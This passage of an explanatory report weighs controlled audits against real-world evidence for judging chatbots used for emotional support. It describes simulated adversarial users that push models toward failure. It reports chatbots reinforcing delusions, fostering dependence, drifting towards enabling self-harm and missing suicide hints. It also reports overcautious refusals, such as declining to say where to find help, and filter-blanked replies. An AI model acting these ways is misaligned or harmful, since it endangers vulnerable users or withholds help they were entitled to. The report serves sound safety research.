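# Controlled tests and real-world evidence in judging the safety of chatbots used for emotional support

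## What it means to call a chatbot safe for emotional support

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn patterns from huge collections of text and write a new reply each time, so nobody can list in advance everything they might say. People tell them about loneliness, panic, failing marriages and thoughts of suicide, and researchers have two main ways of judging whether that is safe. In a controlled audit, researchers choose the messages that go to the chatbot and score its replies against fixed criteria. Real-world evidence comes from people's actual use and includes conversation logs, health records, interviews, surveys and case reports. An audit can establish that a reply was safe, but whether the person was safe is a separate question, and much of the argument in this field comes from confusing the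 two.

### How many people do this

ChatGPT alone has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), so even a minor use involves many people. Estimates of how many people use chatbots for support depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in which one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support, and a smaller share for companionship. Among adults under 30, the figure for emotional support was one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

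KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults at almost the same time and found that 16% had sought mental health information or advice from AI in the past year. That figure includes people who looked up symptoms or compared treatments. Only 9% of adults said they had used AI to talk through personal concerns as they would with a companion. The best current estimate for emotional support in the narrow sense is therefore about a tenth of US adults.

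British figures look much higher, mainly because they cover a wider range of uses. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), 33% of 2,028 UK participants had used AI in the past year for "emotional purposes", which included companionship and social interaction as well as support. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. In the United States, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University used a similarly broad definition and found that 27% of internet-using adults turned to general chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes.

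Some surveys count only people who already use AI, which again raises the percentages. Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, report that 31% of regular users turn to these models for personal and emotional support. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a study in which nearly a third of adult users of generative AI used it for help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half did. This last figure matters more for safety because it means that people who seek emotional support from chatbots are, on average, more distressed than chatbot users overall.

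The share of young people who use chatbots for mental health support varies by country and age. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2%, equivalent to about 8.2 million people, had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports a share of nearly 3% among adolescents in England, with markedly higher use among marginalised and vulnerable young people. Age probably explains part of the gap, since the odds of use in the American survey were more than three times as high at 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14.

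Companies count conversations rather than people, and they report far smaller shares than the surveys do. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT put advice on relationships and feelings, together with personal reflection, at 1.9% of conversations, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) puts all personal guidance at roughly 6% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. More than a third of those conversations are about careers and money, and only 12% are about relationships. These numbers do not contradict the surveys. Someone who asks for help with spreadsheets two hundred times a year and writes once about a divorce would count in a survey as having used the chatbot for support, even though that conversation is only half a percent of their use.

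### General-purpose, companion and purpose-built chatbots

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are assistants for any task. Companion chatbots are characters built for companionship, friendship or romance; Replika and Character.ai are the best-known. Purpose-built chatbots are built for mental health support and often include exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that aims to change habits of thought and action.

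All three have many users. *Me, myself and AI* (Autonomy, 2025) reports that English-language companion apps have over 16 million daily and 68 million monthly users worldwide. Replika's owner reported more than 40 million users in 2025, as cited in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). Wysa, a purpose-built app, has more than 6 million. In the Pew survey, though, 44% of US adults used ChatGPT and about a tenth or fewer used Character.ai, so a large part of the emotional support people get from chatbots very likely comes from products that weren't designed for it.

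Someone reading a safety study needs to know which product the researchers examined, because developers can build quite different software around the same language model. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of purpose-built systems. One system bypassed the language model when it detected talk of suicide or self-harm, and displayed a prewritten message with crisis lines. Results from a test of plain ChatGPT would not apply to that system, or the reverse. For policy, the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) argues that separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship is not meaningful, because the risks come from the underlying technology and the design. That is a reasonable position for a legislator who must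 decide whom a law covers.

Describing an app as a mental health tool does not guarantee that it is safe either. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, an assessment by a US organisation concerned with children and media, found that apps built for mental health were often as unsafe for teenagers as general-purpose chatbots. Testers posing as teenagers could leave Wysa's suicide-crisis pathway with a single denial. Two school-based services did much better, which the assessment attributes to human staff, who telephoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of a simulated crisis.

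### From a message to an outcome

Olisaeloka and colleagues define user safety in digital mental health as protecting people from psychological, physical and informational harm, guarding their privacy and wellbeing, and reducing the risks of use. Because this definition is about people, a claim that a chatbot is safe for emotional support must cover all four links between the chatbot and the user's state: what the user says, what the chatbot replies, how the user takes the reply, and what happens to the user afterwards. No common method covers all four equally well.

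| Evidence | What the user says | What the chatbot replies | How the user takes it | What happens to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled audit | The researchers' choice | Full text, with a score | Nothing | Nothing |
| Conversation logs | Full text | Full text | Only what the user types next | Only if the user returns and mentions it |
| Interviews and surveys | The user's memory | The user's memory | The user's own account | The user's own account |
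| Health records | A clinician's note, if any | A clinician's note, if any | Rarely anything | Diagnoses, appointments, admissions |
| Randomised trials | Transcripts, if researchers keep them | Transcripts, if researchers keep them | Questionnaires | Symptom scores against a comparison group |

Randomised trials, which assign people at random to use the chatbot or not, fall between controlled tests and real-world evidence. The users are real, but the researchers choose who takes part and for how long.

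Careful researchers acknowledge the blanks in the table. Common Sense Media's testers had more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps, and psychiatrists reviewed the transcripts. The organisation still lists long-term outcomes, and whether teenagers act on advice to seek professional help, among the limitations of its tests. Anthropic had access to hundreds of thousands of real conversations, but it concedes that transcripts give little insight into why people asked or how they acted afterwards.

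### One night, five records

In an invented case, a 52-year-old man named Martin has been out of work since a back injury, and his sister pays his rent. At half past one in the morning, he asks a general-purpose chatbot to help him write her a thank-you message, and adds that she would have an easier life without him to carry. Clinicians treat remarks about being a burden as a possible sign of suicidal thinking. The chatbot drafts a warm message and praises his gratitude, but doesn't ask about the remark. Martin replies "thanks, that's good" and sends the draft to his sister. She wakes early, finds the message odd and rings him. They talk for an hour, and later that week he goes to his doctor.

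In a controlled audit, a research team might send the same chatbot a message very like Martin's, or have a simulated user (a language model playing a person in his position) lead up to it over several turns. If the criteria require the chatbot to ask about hints of suicide, this reply fails. The team could repeat the test to work out how often the chatbot misses such a hint, but the test would not include the sister or her phone call.

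A log audit, which reviews a sample of real conversations, would include Martin's exact words only if someone found them. He asked for help with writing and never used the word suicide, so an automatic filter could easily classify the conversation as correspondence. A reviewer who opened it would see that the chatbot missed his hint and that he then seemed content, but the log would not show what happened to him after the conversation.

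A month later, Martin would probably say in a survey that the chatbot was useful. In the KFF poll, 85% of those who had used AI for mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the replies. Martin may not remember the remark, or may not think the night had anything to do with his mental health. An interviewer with an hour might learn about the phone call.

Martin's medical record might mention back pain, unemployment and low mood. It would mention the chatbot only if he or the doctor brought it up, and 63.3% of the young users in the survey by McBain and colleagues had told nobody about their use. Many users never see a clinician. Only 42% of the mental health users KFF surveyed said they had followed up with a mental health professional.

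If Martin had been in a trial, that night would have counted toward his depression score on the next questionnaire, which would then have been averaged with the rest of his group's. Staff might have recorded the night as an adverse event if they had a procedure for asking about such events, but Olisaeloka and colleagues found little systematic monitoring of adverse events in the studies they reviewed.

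So the same night is recorded as a failed test item, a routine writing task, a satisfied customer, a case of low mood and a small change in a mean, and each record could be accurate.

### Failure, harm and benefit

A safety failure is a reply, or the lack of one, that fails the criteria of a test or audit. An outcome is what happens to the person afterwards, such as a change in symptoms, relationships, help-seeking or self-harm. Harm is an outcome worse than the person would have had without the chatbot, and benefit is a better one. Both therefore depend on what would have happened without the chatbot, which nobody can observe directly.

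The chatbot failed Martin that night, but as far as anyone can tell no harm came of it, and the message led to the phone call. To meet the criteria, the chatbot would have had to stop drafting, ask him plainly whether he was thinking of ending his life, and give him a crisis number. He might then have answered honestly and rung the number. But he might also have felt caught out, typed "no", closed the app and left the message unsent, in which case the chatbot would have passed the test without helping him.

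Failures still matter. After the reply missed Martin's hint, what happened that night depended on luck, and his sister might have slept until noon. In Common Sense Media's testing, one of the better-rated school services labelled a disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None". The disclosure came from a tester, who was not harmed. Had it come from a real pupil, the outcome would also have depended on luck, since a counsellor reading the dashboard might have missed the crisis, or a friend might have noticed it first.

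A chatbot can also cause harm with replies that would pass criteria rewarding warmth and validation. For example, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often seek reassurance repeatedly, and the standard treatment is to withhold it so that the anxiety can subside by itself. Common Sense Media points out that reassurance from a chatbot at any hour can strengthen the cycle.

### Three kinds of validity

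Researchers sort the weaknesses of a study under three headings, and a study can be strong under one and poor under another.

A study has internal validity if its comparison is fair. If researchers send two chatbots the same messages under the same conditions, and repeat them often enough to rule out chance, any difference in the replies comes from the chatbots. Comparing people who use chatbots for support with people who don't is much more likely to mislead. McBain and colleagues found that the odds of using a chatbot for mental health advice were 1.89 times as high among young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health. So if users are more depressed than non-users, the depression may well have come before the chatbot use.

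External validity is whether a result holds elsewhere. AISI cautions that performance in controlled tests may not reflect how models behave in the real world, and that developers can update a model after its release. Findings from real conversations may also not generalise if the users are unusual. Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group, and found that 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking. That figure describes such episodes and cannot be applied to chatbot users in general.

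A safety score also needs construct validity, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure. In an earlier study of emotional conversations with Claude, Anthropic found that users' wording typically grew more positive as the conversation went on, and took this as a sign that the chatbot does not reinforce negative patterns. Wording is some evidence of mood but weak evidence of wellbeing the next day, and Martin's "thanks, that's good" would have counted as a positive ending. Audits have the same problem when they award a point for displaying a crisis number and treat that as a measure of keeping someone safe.

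Researchers who prioritize controlled audits argue that only tests let them send the same dangerous message to every chatbot before a vulnerable person does, and see exactly which replies go wrong. Those who prioritize real-world evidence respond that a bad reply to an invented message does not establish how often people get such replies, or whether using the chatbot leaves them worse off.

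## The case for controlled scenarios

Researchers who favour controlled audits argue that language models are unpredictable. Even a little extra context can change a reply completely, so in their view the only way to learn how a chatbot will treat a person in crisis is to test it.

A researcher who invents a user can repeat the test and send every chatbot identical words, which gives the comparison its internal validity. Real conversations rarely allow this. Replika users probably want different things than Claude users do, so a comparison of their logs would mix differences between the users with differences between the products.

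Some dangers are also hard to find in real use because they are rare. Suppose one conversation in 5,000 came from someone in a manic episode who wanted encouragement for a reckless plan. A reviewer drawing conversations at random would have to read about 135,000 to find 27 of them. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, generated 27 conversations of that kind, and 27 for each of 29 other kinds of user. A filter could shorten the search through real logs, but it could easily miss people like Martin.

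The ethical argument for controlled scenarios is that an invented user cannot be harmed. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that simulation allows experiments that would be unethical or infeasible with real people. To test whether one bad reply makes the next one worse, they had to keep the bad reply in one copy of a conversation and replace it in another. Doing that with patients would mean knowingly letting a chatbot encourage someone's delusion.

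Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) write in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* that it is critical to evaluate, before release, how new mental health tools interact with users. Real-world evidence is not available at that stage because the tools have no users yet. It also goes out of date quickly. Companies often replace their models, so a careful study of one model's logs may appear after most people have moved to the next.

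### Fixed questions

In the simplest audit, researchers send a chatbot a single question and record whether it answers. Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, led the best-known study of this kind, published in 2025. His team wrote 30 hypothetical questions about suicide, ranging from requests for statistics to requests for information that could help someone die. According to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025), psychiatrists and clinical psychologists then rated each question from 1 to 5 for the risk that someone could use the answer to enable a suicide.

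The team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every question 100 times each, for a total of 9,000 responses, and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly or declined. All three declined every question in the highest risk category, while ChatGPT and Claude answered every question in the lowest. In the categories between, whether the chatbots answered had little to do with the clinicians' ratings. ChatGPT, for example, answered high-risk questions directly slightly more often (78%) than low-risk ones (73%).

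The chatbots also differed considerably from one another. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, while Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. Gemini withheld even basic public statistics. 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds* reports that ChatGPT often declined low-risk questions about treatment and support, including where to find help online. Refusing to tell someone where to get help is also a safety failure, but a test that scored only dangerous answers would count it as a success.

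Other studies from the period found similar results. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* covers four comparisons between chatbots and clinical benchmarks, and concludes that chatbots assessed very high and very low risk adequately but failed at intermediate risk. In one comparison, which used cases of military veterans, three chatbots underestimated the risk in the most acute cases and overestimated it in the least acute. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran.

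McBain's team ran its tests in October 2024 on models that are now long out of date. The questions are still usable, and Stamatis and colleagues (2026) put them to newer models in *Beyond Simulations*. But Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that fixed questions lose their value as developers tune models, deliberately or not, to score well on them. Fixed questions are also a poor imitation of how people talk about suicide, because people seldom raise it in one clear question.

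### Scripted cases

Researchers can test a chatbot by giving it a written case to respond to. Moore and colleagues, who later analysed the logs of users harmed by chatbots, did this in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025). They gave language models descriptions of people with mental illnesses, to see whether the answers showed stigma, and messages from people with symptoms such as delusions. The models expressed stigma and, as Digital Health Insights reported, often reinforced delusional statements instead of testing them against reality. Newer and larger models did not do consistently better.

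That last result has not held up. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. Martin's thank-you message to his sister is a mild example of this problem.

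Scripts have also been useful for checking products that claim a clinical purpose. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) covers a study in which researchers sent suicidal messages to 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care, and found the mental health products' responses inadequate.

The most elaborate scripted test, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October 2026. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 25 models supplied the replies. Nearly all the conversations had either one user message or three. *DistressBench* found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. Nix (2026) reported the same result for TIME that month in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users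 in Mental-Health Crisis*, which almost certainly describes this research.

Each conversation has its own list of criteria, with a weight from 1 to 20 on each. A panel of three language models decides by majority vote whether the final reply meets each criterion, and the score is the share of the total weight that the reply earns:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

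For a message like Martin's, a clinician might give a reply 20 points for asking directly about suicidal thoughts, 12 for naming a crisis line and 8 for warmth. The reply Martin received was warm but did neither of the other things, so it would score 8 out of 40, or 20%.

The best model in *DistressBench* scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. Models did very well on criteria that required restraint, with the median model meeting 94.5% of the criteria on avoiding harmful content. They did worse on criteria that required them to act. The median was 70.3% for pointing the user to suitable help and 46.0% for de-escalation (trying to calm the situation).

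Rein and colleagues then looked only at conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis. There were 36,337 of these across all models and repeats, and in 12,824 of them (35.3%) the reply missed at least one of the steps the clinician had specified for getting help. Even the strongest model missed at least one step in 15.9% of the crises it recognised.

The problem is less serious than the TIME headline suggests. When the researchers read 200 of the incomplete replies, they found that 94.5% of the conversations offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. In most cases, the chatbot had given general advice where the clinician wanted something specific. The serious failures are the 5.5% of conversations that offered no route to human help.

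A large script library can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. One model returned a blank reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a content filter. It did so in 34.2% of the conversations in which a user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those in which a user was planning suicide. A test that rewards refusals would have counted all these blank replies as passes.

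The scores need careful interpretation. Longer replies have more chances to satisfy a criterion, and when the researchers adjusted for length, the leading model fell from first place to seventh. The way they drafted the lists also put a criterion about disclaimers in every conversation, so the models' low scores on disclaimers (a median of 8.3%) partly reflect that choice. The user's messages are also scripted, so they can't respond to what the chatbot says. If the chatbot asks whether someone is at home, the next message will still be the one the clinician wrote months earlier.

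### Testers posing as teenagers

A human tester can answer the chatbot's questions and use the same app as the public. Researchers and psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI for Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). They used teen accounts, with parental controls or other protections switched on where the company offered them, except for Claude, which had no teen accounts because its terms exclude users under 18.

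The testers covered 13 conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders, mania and psychosis. They described some symptoms in one explicit message and spread others over a long conversation, as a teenager might. They drew on the idea of a duty of care to judge the replies, asking whether the person could be in danger and what reasonable steps would help to prevent harm.

The chatbots handled short, explicit statements about suicide fairly well, and much better than earlier versions had, but their performance dropped sharply in long conversations. They attributed symptoms of a psychiatric emergency to a physical health problem, followed side topics, and kept giving general advice when the teenager needed urgent help. Common Sense Media concluded that teenagers should not use these chatbots for emotional support. The tests are good evidence that the chatbots missed warning signs, but the recommendation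 also depends on what teenagers would do instead, which the testers did not study.

How the tester behaves can make a large difference to the results. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* notes that most chatbots supplied crisis resources in tests that imitated how teenagers disclose suicidal thoughts. It also describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which a fictional 13-year-old who self-harmed received harmful content 44% of the time.

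*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, by Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), is the clearest study comparing kinds of product. They chose 25 heavily visited chatbots, 15 companions and 10 general-purpose assistants, and left out any built for mental health. One investigator played a teenager in three situations adapted from medical teaching cases, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

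| Share of conversations in which the chatbot | General-purpose | Companion |
|---|---|---|
| Got the top rating for clinical appropriateness | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Got the top rating for empathy | 93.3% | 42.2% |
| Recognised the need for more urgent care | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |

Companion chatbots did worse even on empathy, which they are supposed to be good at. Brewster and colleagues held only one conversation per chatbot and situation, so the study is weak evidence about any single product, but gaps this wide across 75 conversations are very unlikely to be due to chance. The conversations date from the first half of 2025, and both kinds of product have changed since.

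### SIM-VAIL and the user who looks for trouble

Human testers are slow and tend to reuse the same few tactics. A simulated user can hold hundreds of conversations and still respond to what the chatbot says. The fullest published example is SIM-VAIL, the framework that Weilnhammer and colleagues described in Nature Medicine in August 2026.

In a "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop" (VAIL), a chatbot's replies can be kind, and harmless to most people, yet reinforce a particular user's problem. For example, a user who is terrified of abandonment asks for reassurance, and the chatbot promises that it will always be there. The user then relies on it more and asks again. No single reply would look alarming to a reviewer.

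To search for such loops, three psychiatrists wrote instructions for 30 profiles of simulated users, one for each combination of five vulnerabilities and six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, which involves a fear of abandonment. The simulated users wanted the chatbot to agree with a distorted belief, give reassurance that made it easier to avoid something, give permission and help for a risky step, form an exclusive bond with them, play down their symptoms, or admire an extreme state of mind.

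The researchers ran each of the 30 profiles three times against each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, for a total of 810 conversations. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the user and was instructed to stay in character while steering towards a safety failure. It could not ask outright for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so any failure had to arise in a more ordinary exchange. Each conversation ended when the simulated user judged that it had found a failure, or after ten turns, each consisting of one message and one reply.

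Automated judges then scored each conversation and each of its turns from 1 to 10 on 13 mental health risks. These included going along with delusions, failing to respond properly to self-harm, encouraging dependence and giving unsuitable medical advice. One risk, "concerning behavior", served as an overall measure. Clinicians who checked a sample found most of the simulated messages plausible.

Overall concern was highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It was also high when users wanted admiration for an extreme state, an exclusive bond or help with a risky step. The combination of a user's condition and what the user wanted mattered more than either alone. Users with obsessive-compulsive disorder usually got acceptable replies, but not when they wanted to depend on the chatbot or plan something risky. When depressed users wanted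 to glorify their condition, the replies shifted towards enabling self-harm.

The kind of harm also varied by condition. With depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, the problems were mainly dependence, avoidance and reassurance. Mania and psychosis brought out more overt dangers, including harm to others. A test that checked only for dangerous instructions would therefore miss the harm to users whom a chatbot was making more dependent.

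The researchers gave the same six aims to simulated adults in good mental health to test whether the aims would draw bad replies from a chatbot regardless of who held them. Concern scores were significantly lower for these adults, so the replies depended on the user's vulnerability as well as on the request.

The nine chatbots differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02 on the ten-point scale, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 did worst. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except in the Grok family. Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also played the user, the researchers repeated its audit with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Its score rose to 1.9, still well below GPT-5's original 3.02, but they did not repeat the audit for the other eight chatbots.

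On average, concern rose as conversations went on, faster with mania and psychosis and more gradually with the other three vulnerabilities. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some worsened gradually, some went wrong almost at once and stayed that way, and some went wrong and recovered. The simulated user pressed for a failure the whole time, so these results are evidence about sustained pressure and do not show that ordinary long conversations deteriorate at the same pace.

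Finally, the researchers tried to break the loop in 482 conversations. They found the first reply in each that scored 7 or more for concern. In one experiment, they rewrote the user's message just before that reply to make it calmer, and had the chatbot answer both versions. The calmer message produced a much less concerning reply. In the other, they kept the user's message but replaced the concerning reply with a safer one, then let both the original and edited conversations continue. The chatbot's next reply was safer in the edited version, and a difference was still detectable five turns later.

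The lasting effect was small, about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, which is unsurprising because the user went straight back to trying to provoke bad replies. Still, the test showed causation, which is rarely possible with logs. In a log, the user's worsening state might cause both a bad reply and the bad replies after it. Here the two copies of the conversation had the same history up to the changed message, so the change must explain the difference. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that a product could use this finding by checking each draft reply for early signs of escalation and rewriting it before the user sees it.

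### How VERA-MH builds and scores a conversation

VERA-MH, which researchers at the mental health company Spring Health developed with clinicians and suicide prevention experts, uses simulated users who play their part rather than act as adversaries. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) write in *VERA-MH* that they rejected scripts because a script cannot adapt to the chatbot's replies. They also rejected paying people to act suicidal, because it raises ethical questions, is expensive and cannot keep up with the release of new models.

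The test uses 100 invented personas, up from ten in the first version. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, thirty at medium risk, thirty at low risk and ten at no risk. The researchers randomly assigned each persona an age, a degree of isolation, a history of suicidal thoughts and a way of disclosing them, choosing each trait independently of the others. They left out race and withheld the personas' names from the language model that plays them, because it might otherwise have portrayed stereotypes. The model can end a conversation if the chatbot is no longer helping, and many of the simulated users did leave in apparent frustration. The recommended test runs two conversations per persona, with up to 30 turns in each.

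An automated judge rates every conversation on five points: whether the chatbot noticed a possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and kept within the limits of an AI. In an early version, the judge read the whole set of criteria and gave a rating, and nobody could tell how it had reached that rating. It now works through a flow chart of up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. The questions on each point start with the most serious failure. The first "yes" sets the rating for that point as either "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal", and the judge moves to the next point. A chatbot is rated "best practice" only if the judge reaches the end without finding a fault.

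For Martin's conversation, the chart would stop early under the first heading because the chatbot overlooked his remark about being a burden. A developer would see which question the chatbot failed on, and so what to fix. The results for a whole chatbot are shown in a grid, with the percentage of conversations at each rating under each heading. There is no overall mark, so being very supportive cannot make up for a habit of not asking about suicide.

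The chart has at least one debatable rule. If the chatbot asks about suicide and the user says no, the judge marks guidance to human care as not relevant. That is fair to the chatbot when the user is well, but people at risk often deny suicidal thoughts. Testers found a real weakness in Wysa when a single denial got them out of its crisis pathway.

### Copying a conversation in SAFE-Teen

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), a study by the evaluation company Vals AI and Stanford University, examines what a chatbot does after a user says no. Twelve clinicians helped design the study and wrote 106 situations involving teenagers aged 13 to 17. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges.

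The simulation runs until the chatbot asks about something the teenager has not mentioned, suggests outside help, or refuses a request. The researchers then copy the conversation and continue each copy with a different reply from the teenager, so the copies are identical up to that point. If the chatbot suggests talking to a parent, the teenager agrees in one copy and declines in the other. If it refuses to offer a diagnosis, the teenager accepts this in one copy, asks again in another way in the second, and applies emotional pressure in the third. Branching turned the 106 situations into 983 versions, and the researchers collected 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots.

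When the teenager pushed back against a refusal, failure rates rose by 11.8 percentage points on diagnosing mental illness, 11.9 on helping with substance misuse and 9.7 on medication advice. When the teenager turned down help from other people, failure rates on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points. How much the teenager disclosed made less difference than either of these behaviors.

The researchers repeated the tests with standing instructions that told the chatbot the user's age and asked it to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and avoid fostering dependence. The overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Instructions can evidently stop a chatbot from doing something, but they help much less when the chatbot has not detected anything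 to respond to.

Some chatbots also save the reasoning they produce before a reply, so the researchers could partly see where things went wrong. When the reasoning mentioned no risk, 66% of the replies failed. The failure rate was only slightly lower, at 58%, when the chatbot identified the risk but did not plan all the necessary steps. It fell to 14% when the chatbot identified the risk and planned every step. In a few cases the chatbot decided in its reasoning to skip or delay a step, nearly always because the teenager had already refused it. Many human listeners would do the same out of tact. Whether it is wrong with a 14-year-old who is hurting herself is a clinical judgement, which was made in advance when the criteria were set.

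Tests of very different design have now found that chatbots respond better to explicit danger than to hints. McBain's questions, Common Sense Media's testers and SAFE-Teen's simulated teenagers all showed this pattern. So did clinician-led tests of six models by the Seattle company Mpathic, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The methods have different flaws, so they are unlikely to have all produced the same false result. This is probably the best-supported finding from controlled audits.

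### Why the scores are not rates

These percentages don't measure a real user's chance of getting a bad reply, largely because SIM-VAIL's simulated users are instructed to look for failures, and most people who use a chatbot are not trying to make it fail. A fifth of the simulated users also had psychosis and another fifth had mania, proportions the researchers chose so they could compare the groups. The simulated users stop when they find a failure, but the results barely changed when the researchers let the shortened conversations continue to ten turns.

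The gentler tests have the same limitation. VERA-MH's personas don't set traps, but nine in ten are at some risk of suicide. SAFE-Teen counts a chatbot as failing a criterion for a whole situation if it fails in any one version of that situation, so the 43.3% is higher than the share of individual conversations that went wrong.

Many audits also leave out the app that people use. SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH reach the model through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs), so they miss whatever the app may add, such as standing instructions, a memory of earlier conversations, filters, or a pop-up with a crisis number. In SAFE-Teen, a single set of instructions removed over two-fifths of the failures, which suggests how much these additions could matter. They can also make things worse, as the filter that blanked out replies to agitated users did in *DistressBench*. Human testers using ordinary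 accounts test the app itself, but they manage far fewer conversations.

Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that SIM-VAIL is for comparing models, not for predicting what will happen to an individual. They nevertheless describe their results as a "risk floor". They argue that 30 profiles, all played by a language model, cannot cover the variety of real psychiatric illness, which differs with age, culture, education and language, so real users will bring out problems that the simulation did not.

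This is convincing as a claim about the range of failures, since the audit found some ways chatbots go wrong and there are very likely others. But the paper's conclusion extends it to a risk floor in human–chatbot interactions generally, which suggests a minimum level of danger for real users. The evidence does not support that, because a simulated user who hunts for failures in a model without its product's safeguards could easily produce higher scores than real people would, even if real people are more varied.

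## The case for studying real conversations and health records

Jared Moore's team tested chatbots with scripted messages from people with delusions before it began collecting real logs. "Our previous work was in simulation," Moore told Futurism for *Crunching Numbers*, adding that data from actual users seemed the natural next step. Researchers who prefer this kind of evidence argue that a test can contain only what its designers thought of. Few designers would have thought of two users in the logs that Moore and colleagues described in March 2026. One pasted the same ritual text into successive conversations to preserve a chatbot's personality, and the other, a screenwriter, fell in love with a character from the script.

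Real conversations can also run far longer than any audit. SIM-VAIL stops after ten turns and VERA-MH after 30, while the longest conversation in Moore's logs has 5,067 messages, and one participant's logs span 1,006 days. The median conversation had only 14 messages, so a short test matches an ordinary chat fairly well, but it can't reproduce the months over which some people lost touch with reality. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on how to assess chatbot safety, argues that a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. Some of the harms it lists, such as lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, can occur even when no single message looks unsafe.

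Logs also preserve people's own wording. Audits have found that chatbots miss hints, but researchers invented those hints. Moore and colleagues warn that people may use many euphemisms for suicide, and only real conversations can show which ones.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

Between September 2025 and January 2026, Moore and colleagues advertised for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and asked them to upload their logs. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories. The researchers excluded logs that weren't in English, couldn't be processed, or showed no signs of delusions. That left 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people, mostly with GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI has since replaced.

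The team read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes, which are labels for things a user or chatbot does in a message, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient". After three rounds of trial coding, they had 28. They could not label nearly 400,000 messages by hand, so they used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to score how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it.

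To check the model, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one. The model agreed with the majority on 77.9% of them. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, because two raters who answered at random would often give the same answer. Cohen's kappa is a measure that removes the luck:

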